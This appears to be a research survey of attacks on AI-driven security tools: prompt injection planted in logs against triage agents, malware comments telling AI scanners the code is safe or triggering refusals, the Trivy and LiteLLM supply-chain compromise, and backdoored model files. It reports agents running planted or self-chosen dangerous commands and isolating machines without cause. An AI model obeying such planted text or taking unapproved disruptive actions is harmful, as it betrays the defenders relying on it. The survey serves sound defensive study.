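These results seem to contradict *Poisoning the Watchtower*, where many attacks succeeded even when answers had a fixed format. But the formal request also told the agent to look for particular signs of intrusion and list them, and it included a sample answer with the "suspicious" field set to true. A model that tended to copy the sample would resist this attack but might also raise false alarms on clean machines, and Nakajima reports no trials on them.

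The planted text may also have suited the looser requests better because it asked for a particular sentence, which doesn't fit the required JSON. An attacker who guessed the format could ask for a false value instead. Requiring an agent to cite evidence is easy and probably helps, but the near-zero rates are for an attack that wasn't adapted to that requirement.

### Injection filters on log text

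A SOC could add a separate injection filter without changing its assistant, but Microsoft's and Google's filters missed nearly all of the planted text in LogJack, Shah's test of debugging agents. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI did no better, detecting one of the 32 attacks and wrongly flagging a harmless record. Amazon's filter couldn't detect the attacks because the logs arrived as tool results, which it doesn't inspect.

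Log formatting seems to hide these attacks because timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted repair instruction look routine. Lowering a filter's threshold might catch more attacks, but it would also flag genuine repair instructions, which are common in logs, and give analysts more false alarms to close.

The phrase filter in *Poisoning the Watchtower* reduced the success rate of forged structure in summaries from 75 to 27 per cent. The researchers wrote both the filter and the attacks, so an attacker who chose other words would probably do better. Neither a phrase filter nor a classifier that checks one log entry at a time can reliably deal with text split across several entries.

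Some of the agents' own models were much better detectors. In Shah's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out the injection in 128 of 160 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 115, whereas GPT-4o did so in 15 and Llama 3.3 70B in none. Sonnet ran dangerous commands in 31 trials and Opus in 25, and Shah concludes that detecting an attack doesn't stop a model from running them. The totals alone don't prove this, because those trials could all be among the 45 in which Sonnet missed the injection and the 32 in which Opus did.

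In one of Shah's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address to which the command would have sent data, but ran the rest, which changed a production setting. A SOC should therefore stop an agent and alert a person when the agent reports an injection, instead of trusting it to continue safely.

Checking the agent's proposed command worked better than checking the log. A program can recognise that a command changes access rights or downloads and runs a file, whatever reason the agent gives. Shah describes these checks as only partly successful, but they don't depend on how well the attacker has imitated a log.

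### From planted text to commands

An agent that can run commands may act on planted text before anyone reads its summary. Shah's LogJack measures this with two rates. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share with any dangerous command, including ones the model wrote itself. Shah also ran each model 50 times on harmless records to see how often it issued dangerous commands without an attack.

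| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

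Six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models, ran at least one planted command that would have executed the attacker's code on the machine. Devstral's stated reason for one of its commands was that the solution was documented in the log. The model then changed an account's access rights exactly as the attacker had asked.

For most models, the influence rate is far above the rate on harmless records, so the attacks clearly changed their behaviour. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands in 15.6 per cent of attack trials and 18 per cent of harmless ones, so the attacks may have had no effect on it.

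The hijack rate shows that the attacks had some effect. Opus began with the attacker's exact command in 14 of the 25 attack trials in which it ran a dangerous command. The other 11 make up about 7 per cent of all attack trials, whereas Opus ran a dangerous command in 18 per cent of trials on harmless records. Opus may have become more cautious when it detected an attack, or the two sets of records may have differed in other ways. Some of the harmless records were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made, which made models more likely to repeat them. The test also used only ten harmless records, five times each, so the nine trials with a dangerous command could have come from as few as two records.

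Incident-response agents that act without good reason are a problem even when no one plants text. They also make an attacker's task easier, because a few suspicious-looking events may trigger a disruptive response. *OpenSec* (2026) is a simulated environment that measures this tendency. In its first published results, three of four models took containment action, such as isolating a machine, in all 40 episodes.

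The developer later tested eight models and reported the results in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (jbarnes850, 2026). All eight correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they acted in 45 to 97.5 per cent of the episodes they should have left alone. The rate was 92.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. The exact figures are uncertain because the first version gave GPT-5.2 a false-positive rate of at least 90 per cent. Even so, an agent that isolates machines this readily should need approval to do so.

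In LogJack, instructing models to investigate without making repairs stopped most of the planted commands. It also stopped every model from issuing dangerous commands in response to the harmless records. But this instruction is no use to a SOC that bought an agent to respond within seconds.

### Restricting actions to trusted values

Xuan Dong Nguyen studied a deployed system in which a language model reads logs and changes a firewall with no person in between. In an attack Nguyen calls actuator hijacking, an outsider does something on a monitored machine that the system records, and the log entry makes the model carry out a harmful privileged action. The attacker needs no access to the SOC. In one scenario, the system blocked its own network gateway, the device that connects the network to the outside.

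The defence, provenance-bound actuator gating, controls the model's actions instead of changing the log. Ordinary software first splits each entry into fields and records where each value came from. When the model proposes a privileged action, a gate outside the model checks every value in it and allows only those from trusted fields, which excludes any value the model took from free text.

Suppose an outsider fails to log in and uses the username field to claim that the real attacker is at another address. The gate trusts the address the connection came from because the server recorded it. If the model tries to make the firewall block the address named in the username, the gate rejects the request. The gate does not consider the model's reasons, so the attacker gains nothing by writing a more persuasive message.

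In eight test scenarios, Nguyen hijacked the undefended system in three and the fully defended system in none. The test was very small and covered one model in one deployment. A defence that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all eight scenarios about one time in ten.

The idea is sound for actions that need a specific value, but how well it protects depends on which fields are trusted. Web servers behind a proxy often log a client address taken from a header that the client can write, so a field that looks reliable may hold whatever the attacker typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* similarly separates values that the cloud provider records from values that the client supplies, and groups events only by the provider's values.

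A trusted value can also be the wrong one to act on. If an attacker sends traffic through a partner company's server, the log correctly records that server's address, and the gate would let the agent block the partner. Agent-Lock, a design by Samuel Addington, covers some of these cases by checking proposed actions against the organisation's records of its machines, accounts and approved changes. It also blocks sequences of actions that would cut off the main monitoring or login systems. A rule like this would stop an agent from isolating a critical server even if the server's address came from a trusted field.

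Neither kind of check can make an agent act when planted text has led it to do nothing. Nakajima found the same limit when restricting an agent's permissions. Velociraptor's investigator role can read most evidence but can't run arbitrary commands. Using that role instead of administrator access blocked the attacks in which planted text made the agent run programs, move to other machines or send data out. It didn't stop the agent from hiding a threat or blaming a harmless task. A SOC needs another way to catch those mistakes, such as a fixed rule that sends every severe alert to a person regardless of the agent's verdict.

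### Evidence from deployed products

Most of these experiments used synthetic logs and agents that the researchers built, without the processing and protections that a production system may have. A few researchers have attacked real products, but most of these are for developers and cloud administrators rather than SOC analysts.

Tenable (2025), a security company, reported that planted text could affect Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's tool for summarising cloud logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, the researchers sent a test application a request with their text in the header that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The resulting summary could show the reader a phishing link. Google fixed this by no longer making web addresses in log summaries clickable. This removes an easy way to exploit the reader, but doesn't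 by itself prevent planted text from changing the summary.

In August 2026, researchers from the startup Tenet presented an attack called GhostJacking at the DEF CON 34 conference. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, one version began with a request that Cloudflare's web firewall blocked and logged. The logged request included text that resembled a finding from a security scanner. When a user asked a coding agent to review the errors, the agent tried to fix the finding by changing the records that direct the company's web and email traffic, which would let the attacker reroute that traffic.

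Tenet reported a 90 per cent success rate for this attack against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. The same model never copied a planted command in LogJack, though it did run dangerous commands of its own. Tenet's attack didn't depend on exact copying, because the text presented a finding for the agent to resolve. The users in Tenet's tests had also asked for repairs. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* notes that Tenet was founded to protect organisations from rogue agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The coverage doesn't include the number of trials behind the 90 per cent figure. Still, the difference between the two results is a good reason not to treat a score of zero on one benchmark as proof that a model is safe with logs.

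No one appears to have published tests of planted log text on models released in the second half of 2026. Newer models may well resist it better, as the Claude models did than GPT-4o in LogJack. But OpenSec's results suggest that recognising threats and leaving harmless events alone are skills that don't necessarily improve together.

The closest match to a real SOC is *Poisoning the SOC*, a project that John Seymour of Salesforce presented at DEF CON 34. Seymour describes listing the attacker-controlled fields that reach a production SIEM, then testing whether text in each one reaches the agents and changes their conclusions. The published abstract gives no success rates to compare with the laboratory figures. A SOC can test which fields reach its own agent by putting a harmless marker in each one and seeing which markers arrive. This would also reveal fields that hold far more text than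 documented.

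## Malicious code that addresses the AI scanner

An attacker who plants text in a log entry usually controls only one or two fields, but a malware author writes the whole file. Scanners that use a language model typically extract readable text from a file, such as comments and stored strings, give it to the model, and ask what the code does. Comments and unused strings don't affect how a program runs, so an attacker can write anything in them without breaking the malware. Since at least early 2025, some malware authors have used them to address the model.

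Finding text addressed to an AI scanner in real malware shows only that someone attempted an evasion. To show that the evasion works, a researcher has to establish that a scanner catches the code without the text but misses it with the text. Almost all the public cases are evidence only of an attempt.

### Claiming that the code is safe

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program that its author named Skynet. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products. In one string, the program's author told any model reading the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the code on two general models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, rather than on a commercial scanner. Both ignored the request and continued the analysis.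 The program seemed unfinished because it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it may have been an experiment.

Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented case. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's Talos research group, instead names FRUITSHELL as the first. FRUITSHELL is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its opening comment is an instruction to AI systems not to analyse the file, on the false grounds that it only generates prime numbers. The two claims can both be true if FRUITSHELL was in circulation before anyone wrote about it. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that Google has seen FRUITSHELL in real attacks. Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four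 actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is poor evidence that it works.

In late 2025, Koi Security found a similar message in a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitated the name of a popular code-checking plugin. When installed, it sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker. Version 1.2.1 also had an unused string describing the code as legitimate and already tested. Koi's AI-based scanner flagged the package because of this string. Koi says it doesn't know whether the string worked against any other tool.

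OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database, warned in February 2024 that any computer with the package should be considered fully compromised. But Koi found that the databases had flagged only an older version, 1.1.6, and that npm had not removed any version, so the package survived. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was still available and had been downloaded 18,988 times, though nothing connects those downloads to the planted string.

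### Getting the scanner to stop

More recent malware often tries to stop the analysis altogether. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. An attacker can put one of these requests in a comment and hope that the model refuses to analyze the file.

UNC6780, a criminal group also known as TeamPCP, appears to have tried this alongside its attacks on the software supply chain. Help Net Security, summarising Mandiant's 2026 report, lists prompt injection against LLM-based security scanners among the group's techniques. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), citing a September report by Google, says some malware loaders (programs that fetch or start other malware) contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The text was "likely intended" to make scanners refuse the file and skip the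 malicious JavaScript below it. Neither account names a scanner that refused or explains how investigators caught these files.

Hades, a June 2026 campaign against PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, provides more evidence about detection. SC Media reports that Hades follows the pattern of TeamPCP's earlier malware, although another group could have copied it. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), one security company found that the packages contained forged system instructions and text designed to trigger a refusal, and another found an instruction to report the code as clean. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) says the company quarantined six packages from the campaign within 30 minutes of publication. The attackers had uploaded these Python packages with a JavaScript tool, an oddity that Endor Labs describes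 as an immediate red flag and that comments inside the files could not have hidden.

UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon in a script it used against a target in Ukraine to install further malware. ESET named the comment GuardBreaker and takes it as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The coverage doesn't name a scanner that the comment stopped.

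Other attackers have tried to make the model stop its analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes macOS.Gaslight, which the research group SentinelLabs linked to North Korea. The malware contained 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, memory faults and disk errors, so that an AI agent might conclude that its session had failed. XProtect, Apple's built-in malware detector, still flagged the file because it matched a known family of signatures. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

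There appears to be no public case in which a scanner in regular use missed malware because of text like this. That is only mildly reassuring, since researchers might never find a file that fooled every scanner.

### What the model's verdict can decide

Most of the files above left evidence that a comment couldn't change. Security products often combine several kinds, which the npm package illustrates:

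- A signature check compares the file with known malware. It could have recognised code reused from version 1.1.6.
- A sandbox runs the package on an isolated machine and records what it does. It could have seen the package send out environment variables during installation.
- A reputation check looks at facts about the package, such as a name very close to that of a popular plugin.
- A language model reads the code and explains what it seems to do.

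Text planted in a file directly affects only the model, so the damage depends on how the product combines the model's result with those of its other checks. If any one check can block a file, an attacker who fools the model still has to get past the rest. But some products may use the model to dismiss false alarms from the other checks, in which case fooling it could cancel a correct alarm from the sandbox. Where the model is the only check, one successful injection is enough to get the file cleared. Check Point warned in 2025 that a model might make the final decision on a file and even be allowed to run commands on the analyst's machine.

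A refusal can do as much harm as a wrong verdict if the product treats "no finding" as "clean". ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) reports that ESET advises companies to find out what their tool does when the model refuses or can't finish. A missing answer should trigger more checks, and no model should clear code alone. A security team can test this by making the model time out on a harmless file and seeing where the file goes next.

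The other checks can fail too. Skynet looked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, a common way for malware to hide its behavior from a sandbox. If the sandbox detects nothing and no signature matches, the verdict depends more on the AI model. But Juraj Janosik of ESET argues in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that some older detection layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such layers, but an ordinary signature did detect Gaslight, which supports his point.

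### Controlled tests of misleading comments

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured how much this kind of text affects a model. Cloudflare hosts small programs for its customers and uses AI to look for abuse. In March 2026, it found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems. Its researchers then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that they knew were malicious or abusive. They used 18,400 calls to seven unnamed models to judge the scripts.

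Even without any notices, the models detected only 67.3 per cent of the scripts on average. The notices clearly hurt one of the cheaper models, whose detection rate fell from 90 to 67 per cent with as few as 20 comments. But at 1,000 comments, another cheaper model's rate rose to 91 per cent, and a flagship model's rose from 67 to 76 per cent.

Cloudflare also compared results by how much of the file the notices took up.

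| Share of the file | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| No notices | 67.3% |
| Less than 1% | 53.3% |
| More than 25% | 99% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can mislead a model while a large number give the attacker away. But file size may explain much of this pattern. Twenty short comments make up less than 1 per cent of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models did badly on large files. With or without the comments, they detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 per cent of those over 3 megabytes. An attacker might therefore gain more by hiding malicious code in a large, harmless library than by adding comments to sway the model.

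The study also used only malicious scripts, so a model that flagged every file full of notices would get a perfect score, even if it blocked harmless programs too. When scripts contained 1,000 comments, some flagship models refused to answer or gave garbled answers. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of at least some of its detection rates, but a product that needs a clear verdict before it blocks a file might let these scripts through.

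In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) attacked AI tools that do a related task, checking new code for security flaws. They tested four detectors, built on Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with 125 examples of a common programming error. Comments that falsely claimed the code was safe changed the verdict from "vulnerable" to "benign" more than 90 per cent of the time on every detector, and every time on one. The code itself stayed the same, so this is a demonstrated evasion.

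These rates are for an attacker who can read the detector's explanations and retry many times. A simple comment written without that feedback succeeded far less often. All four underlying models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. Still, showing outsiders a scanner's reasoning helps attackers unnecessarily.

Fetterman's survey comes closer to the malware attackers actually use. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs.

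### Planted text as a warning sign

Legitimate programs rarely contain text assuring an AI that the code is safe, and requests for help with a nuclear weapon are rarer still. Such text can therefore expose the malware it was meant to protect, as happened with the npm package. Talos searches for this kind of language. Fetterman argues that it is always detectable because it has to be in plain text for the model to read it.

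A scanner can process a hostile sentence without flagging it. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests, the false claims looked like a developer's ordinary notes about why an error couldn't occur. A search for messages addressed to AI would probably miss such notes, including in real malware, so collections built from these searches may make attackers look clumsier than they are.

The signal can also produce false alarms, because applications built on language models contain prompts and many projects now include instructions for coding assistants. Cloudflare warns that scanners could misclassify legitimate AI applications for this reason. An attacker might also add a suspicious message to someone else's harmless project to get it blocked, though this is hypothetical.

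Defenders disagree about whether to remove comments before the model analyzes the code. Cloudflare recommends doing so. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments, because earlier research found that they help models find flaws. They had more success with two narrower methods. In one, a separate model removed only the claims that the visible code couldn't confirm. In the other, the detector received an earlier analysis of a comment-free copy of the code. Telling the detector to distrust comments gave limited protection.

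Stripping comments also wouldn't have removed the messages in Skynet or the npm package, because both were stored as strings, which are part of the program. Deleting every string could hide web addresses and commands that reveal what the malware does. A scanner can keep this evidence by using a separate program to search the original file for planted text, then giving the model a cleaned copy. If the search finds a message addressed to an AI, the file should go to a person or a sandbox even if the model classifies it as harmless.

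## From a vulnerability scanner to a model gateway: the Trivy and LiteLLM compromise

Planted text works only if it misleads a model. In March 2026, TeamPCP, the criminal group linked to some of the text addressed to AI scanners, attacked the software around the models instead. It put code that stole passwords and access keys into Trivy, a free scanner for known security flaws in software. Five days later, TeamPCP used one of the stolen keys to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular model gateway.

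TeamPCP got from Trivy to LiteLLM through build systems, which automatically test, package and publish new code. A build system often runs a security scanner and may also hold the keys for publishing releases and using cloud accounts. Anyone who controls the scanner can look for those keys.

### Credentials left valid at Aqua Security

Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, gives a timeline of the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and stole a privileged access token (a string that programs use like a password). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked.

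The vulnerability record reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* suggests that the attackers may have kept their access because Aqua didn't revoke all the credentials at once. Replacing them took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets as Aqua created them.

On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also changed two GitHub Actions, reusable steps that other projects include in their builds. Most projects refer to an action by a tag, a readable label such as a version number. A tag can be moved to different code, and the attackers moved nearly all the tags for these two actions. Builds that had run safely for months began to run the attackers' code, even though users had changed nothing.

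According to Aqua's timeline and the vulnerability record, the attackers altered 76 of the 77 tags in the main action, trivy-action. Aqua gives the number as 75 in one passage, but 76 fits better with its statement that only version 0.35.0 was unaffected. The attackers also altered all seven tags in the other action, setup-trivy.

The altered code was hard to spot. For each tag, the attackers copied the author, dates and message of the original change, though they couldn't copy GitHub's signature. Their script stole credentials first and then ran the real scan, so users got the results they expected. On machines hosted by GitHub, the script read secrets from the memory of the program running the build.

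Aqua says it contained the attack within about three hours, but some of the altered tags stayed available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub (a registry of packaged software) and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial products, which it builds on a separate system.

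### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, was one of the companies affected by the altered Trivy. On 23 March, attackers published malicious versions of two of its code-editor extensions and changed two of its GitHub Actions (Checkmarx, 2026). Investigators at first saw only one altered tag in one of the actions. Three days later, Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reported that all 91 of that action's tags were compromised. McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, counts 126 across both actions. Customers who had checked only for the first reported tag could have wrongly concluded that their builds were safe.

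LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy, and it didn't specify a version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every step of the build shared one environment, which contained long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI and other registries. The compromised scanner could therefore read keys it didn't need.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Thirteen minutes later, they uploaded version 1.82.8. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and left its code on GitHub unchanged, so someone reviewing that code would have found nothing wrong.

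LiteLLM had some warning, because Aqua had published guidance for users on 20 March and told them on 22 March to replace every secret that a compromised version could have reached. If LiteLLM had replaced its PyPI token by the morning of 24 March, the stolen one would have been useless.

Some accounts of the attack include steps that the evidence doesn't support. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a detailed analysis by the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, attributes the LiteLLM compromise to a malicious Checkmarx scanner. LiteLLM, PyPI and the formal advisory, OSV's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), all attribute it to Trivy. The confusion may have arisen because LiteLLM version 1.82.7 sent stolen data to a domain that imitated Checkmarx's name.

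Another claim, that LiteLLM carried a bot called "hackerbot-claw", seems to merge two events. LiteLLM, PyPI and FutureSearch describe malware that steals credentials, and none mentions such a bot in the packages. The name appears to come from an automated GitHub account that was attacking badly configured projects in late February, around the time Trivy lost its first token.

### How the malicious versions ran

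The two LiteLLM versions stole much the same material, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. Version 1.82.7 had its malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that runs the gateway, so a developer who used only LiteLLM's other functions was safe. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts. LWN, a Linux news site, points out that its malicious code could therefore run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

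The extra file also exposed the attack. It started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until the computer froze. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch whose code editor had fetched an MCP package, which in turn fetched LiteLLM. He investigated with the help of an AI coding agent and found the malware. When FutureSearch warned others on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, and someone using the project owner's account closed it.

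Without that mistake, the malicious versions might have stayed up much longer. The engineer hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM, and other victims may not have known they had it.

### How long and how many?

Reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and puts the quarantine at 11:25 UTC. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours.

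The best figure for the time from upload to quarantine is 2 hours and 32 minutes, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so it can't have quarantined the package in response after only 46 minutes. For anyone checking old build records, the safest window is the one LiteLLM gives its users, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by which time the packages had been deleted.

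The best-known download figure, FutureSearch's count of 46,996 for the two versions, covers only the shorter window of 46 minutes. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads during the whole attack. The two counts are compatible, since the rates are about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute.

The number of working gateways that ran the malware is unknown and probably far below the number of downloads, so neither figure is a count of victims. One organisation's build system can download a package many times in a day. About a third of the downloads that FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, whose malware ran only if the gateway code did. Anyone running LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe, because that image specified exact versions of its components.

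In August, researchers began to analyse a large collection of files that the attackers had stolen. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. Another, Hudson Rock, linked its copy to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). A third, SOCRadar, identified 2,188 organisations. The lower number in the title of The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) probably comes from SOCRadar's count, although the article reports CloudSEK's total.

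Most of the stolen data came from the Trivy compromise, although early headlines blamed LiteLLM for all of it. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* reports SOCRadar's finding that the attackers had taken 95 per cent of the identified organisations' data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. LiteLLM could therefore have been the first to expose data from only about 110 organisations. The real number may be higher, since the collection may not include everything the attackers stole.

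All these totals measure exposure, and CloudSEK stresses that they don't show how many organisations the attackers later broke into. They may also miss some victims, because many files contain passwords but nothing that identifies their owner. Some reports, including SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, counted the collection's roughly 430,000 files as 430,000 affected build pipelines. Hudson Rock could attribute only 118,829 build records to a company, and a single pipeline can produce a new record each time it runs.

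### What a model gateway holds and sees

Suppose a triage agent uses a gateway to reach its model. The agent sends a request containing its standing instructions, the log entries and a list of the tools it can use. The gateway checks the agent's own key, chooses a model provider, attaches the key for that provider and forwards the request. The answer comes back through the gateway. The connections on either side of the gateway may be encrypted, but the gateway has to decrypt the text to process it.

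An organisation may put many applications behind one gateway to manage costs and access in one place. The gateway then holds the provider keys and the settings that determine which model each application uses, and it may also keep a record of past requests. Someone who breaks into the gateway could get all the keys, rather than the single key they might get from one application. According to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, the data exposed in the campaign included both model keys and gateway settings.

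The malware in LiteLLM mainly stole credentials. FutureSearch found that it also tried to spread through clusters of connected machines. FutureSearch advised users to look for a program left behind on infected computers. There appears to be no public evidence that the malware recorded prompts, changed answers or interfered with a security product.

But version 1.82.7 ran inside the gateway software, where different code could have let an attacker read a security team's requests and learn whether the team had noticed the intrusion. The attacker could also have removed an incriminating log entry before the model received it, or changed the verdict from "malicious" to "benign" on the way back. They could also have sent the request to a weaker model and returned its answer under the expected model's name.

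In each case the provider's model would be intact, so testing it directly would show nothing wrong. Neither injection filters nor a more resistant model would help. A team could detect some of these cases by comparing the provider's record of a request and answer with what the security tool sent and received, if it can get that record without going through the gateway.

A stolen provider key gives an attacker less power than control of the gateway. The attacker can use the model at the victim's expense and perhaps exhaust the usage limit, but normally can't read or change other requests. A key with administrator rights over the gateway is more dangerous because it may let the attacker change where requests go.

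TeamPCP was collecting credentials from thousands of organisations and had little reason to alter any one company's alerts. An intruder trying to stay hidden in a particular network would have much more reason to alter its alerts. Credential theft alone can still disrupt a defence, because the victim may have to shut down the gateway and replace its keys. Every security tool that relies on the gateway then loses its model while the team is investigating a breach, so the team needs a way to handle alerts without the model.

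### Controls that would have broken the chain

The attackers depended on several weaknesses in turn, and fixing any one of them could have stopped or greatly limited the attack on LiteLLM.

| Weakness | Control |
|---|---|
| Some of Aqua's old credentials still worked after 1 March | Revoke every old credential before the new ones go into use |
| LiteLLM's build ran whatever version of Trivy it received | Specify a reviewed version by its hash |
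| The scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing keys | Run the scanner separately, with only the keys it needs |
| The stolen PyPI token still worked on 24 March | Publish with tokens that expire within minutes |
| Users' builds installed the newest LiteLLM automatically | Fix the version by hash, or wait a few days before installing |

Checkmarx, like Aqua, had trouble replacing every credential. It began replacing them on 23 March, and on 2 April it still had no evidence that anyone had accessed its data. Checkmarx (2026) later reported that attackers had copied data from its GitHub repositories on 30 March. On 22 April, the attackers used cached credentials to publish more malicious releases. McCarthy attributes part of this second wave to Docker Hub credentials that still worked 30 days after the first clean-up. On 9 May, the attackers used access from the March incident to publish a malicious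 plugin for Jenkins, a common build system.

A company can miss a credential if it doesn't know a copy exists, so it needs a list of its credentials before an attack. It should also test that old credentials no longer work.

Fixing a version by its hash is more reliable than using a tag, because an attacker can't put different code behind the same hash. Aqua warns that GitHub's "Immutable" badge doesn't prove a tag is safe, because the badge appeared next to the poisoned tags. FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that listed LiteLLM as a dependency had version requirements that allowed a malicious release. A developer can protect their own builds with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every component, but this doesn't protect people who install the developer's package separately.

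PyPI also recommends waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days, which would have been more than long enough here. But waiting only helps if someone finds the malware in the meantime, and here the person who found it had installed the release within minutes. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to exempt those fixes from the wait.

Separating the scanner from the publishing keys may be the most useful control, because it works even if the scanner is malicious. LiteLLM has since decided to run its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. The same idea applies to a model gateway. If each security tool has its own key, the team can cancel one without stopping the others. But if one gateway stores all the keys, an attacker who takes it over gets all of them, so critical security tools may need their own gateway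 or a direct connection to the provider.

Restricting where a build system can send data would also help, though the Trivy malware had a way around it. If it couldn't reach the attackers' server, it tried to upload the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, and most builds need access to GitHub.

### Short-lived keys and later attacks

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones issued to an approved build process. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the attack. That is probably right for this attack, since TeamPCP used a stolen token to upload the packages from outside the build system.

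Later attackers found ways around this protection. A token that expires quickly is little protection if malware is already running when the build system issues it. In April, a build at Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, automatically fetched one of the malicious Checkmarx images, and the malware stole a short-lived publishing token. McCarthy reports that the attackers then hijacked Bitwarden's command-line tool on npm, where users downloaded it 334 times in 93 minutes.

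In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen login tokens for GitHub's command-line tool both to push malicious packages to PyPI and Docker and to approve them. PyPI had recommended an approval step after the March attack, but that step can't stop an attacker who has also stolen the approver's access. A second person should approve each release using something a stolen token can't supply, such as a physical security key.

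## Poisoned training data and backdoored weights

An attacker who controls a model gateway can change a model's answers without touching the model. Changing the model itself is usually harder, but every copy of the altered model then contains the change, including copies that other companies build into their products. An attacker can hide code in the model's file or train a backdoor into its weights, and the usual checks on downloaded software address only the hidden code.

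### Hidden code and hidden behaviour

Loading some model files can run code. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install a program, and these run even if nobody asks the model a question. Defenders can scan the file for suspicious instructions or require a format such as safetensors, which holds only the weights and a description of their layout.

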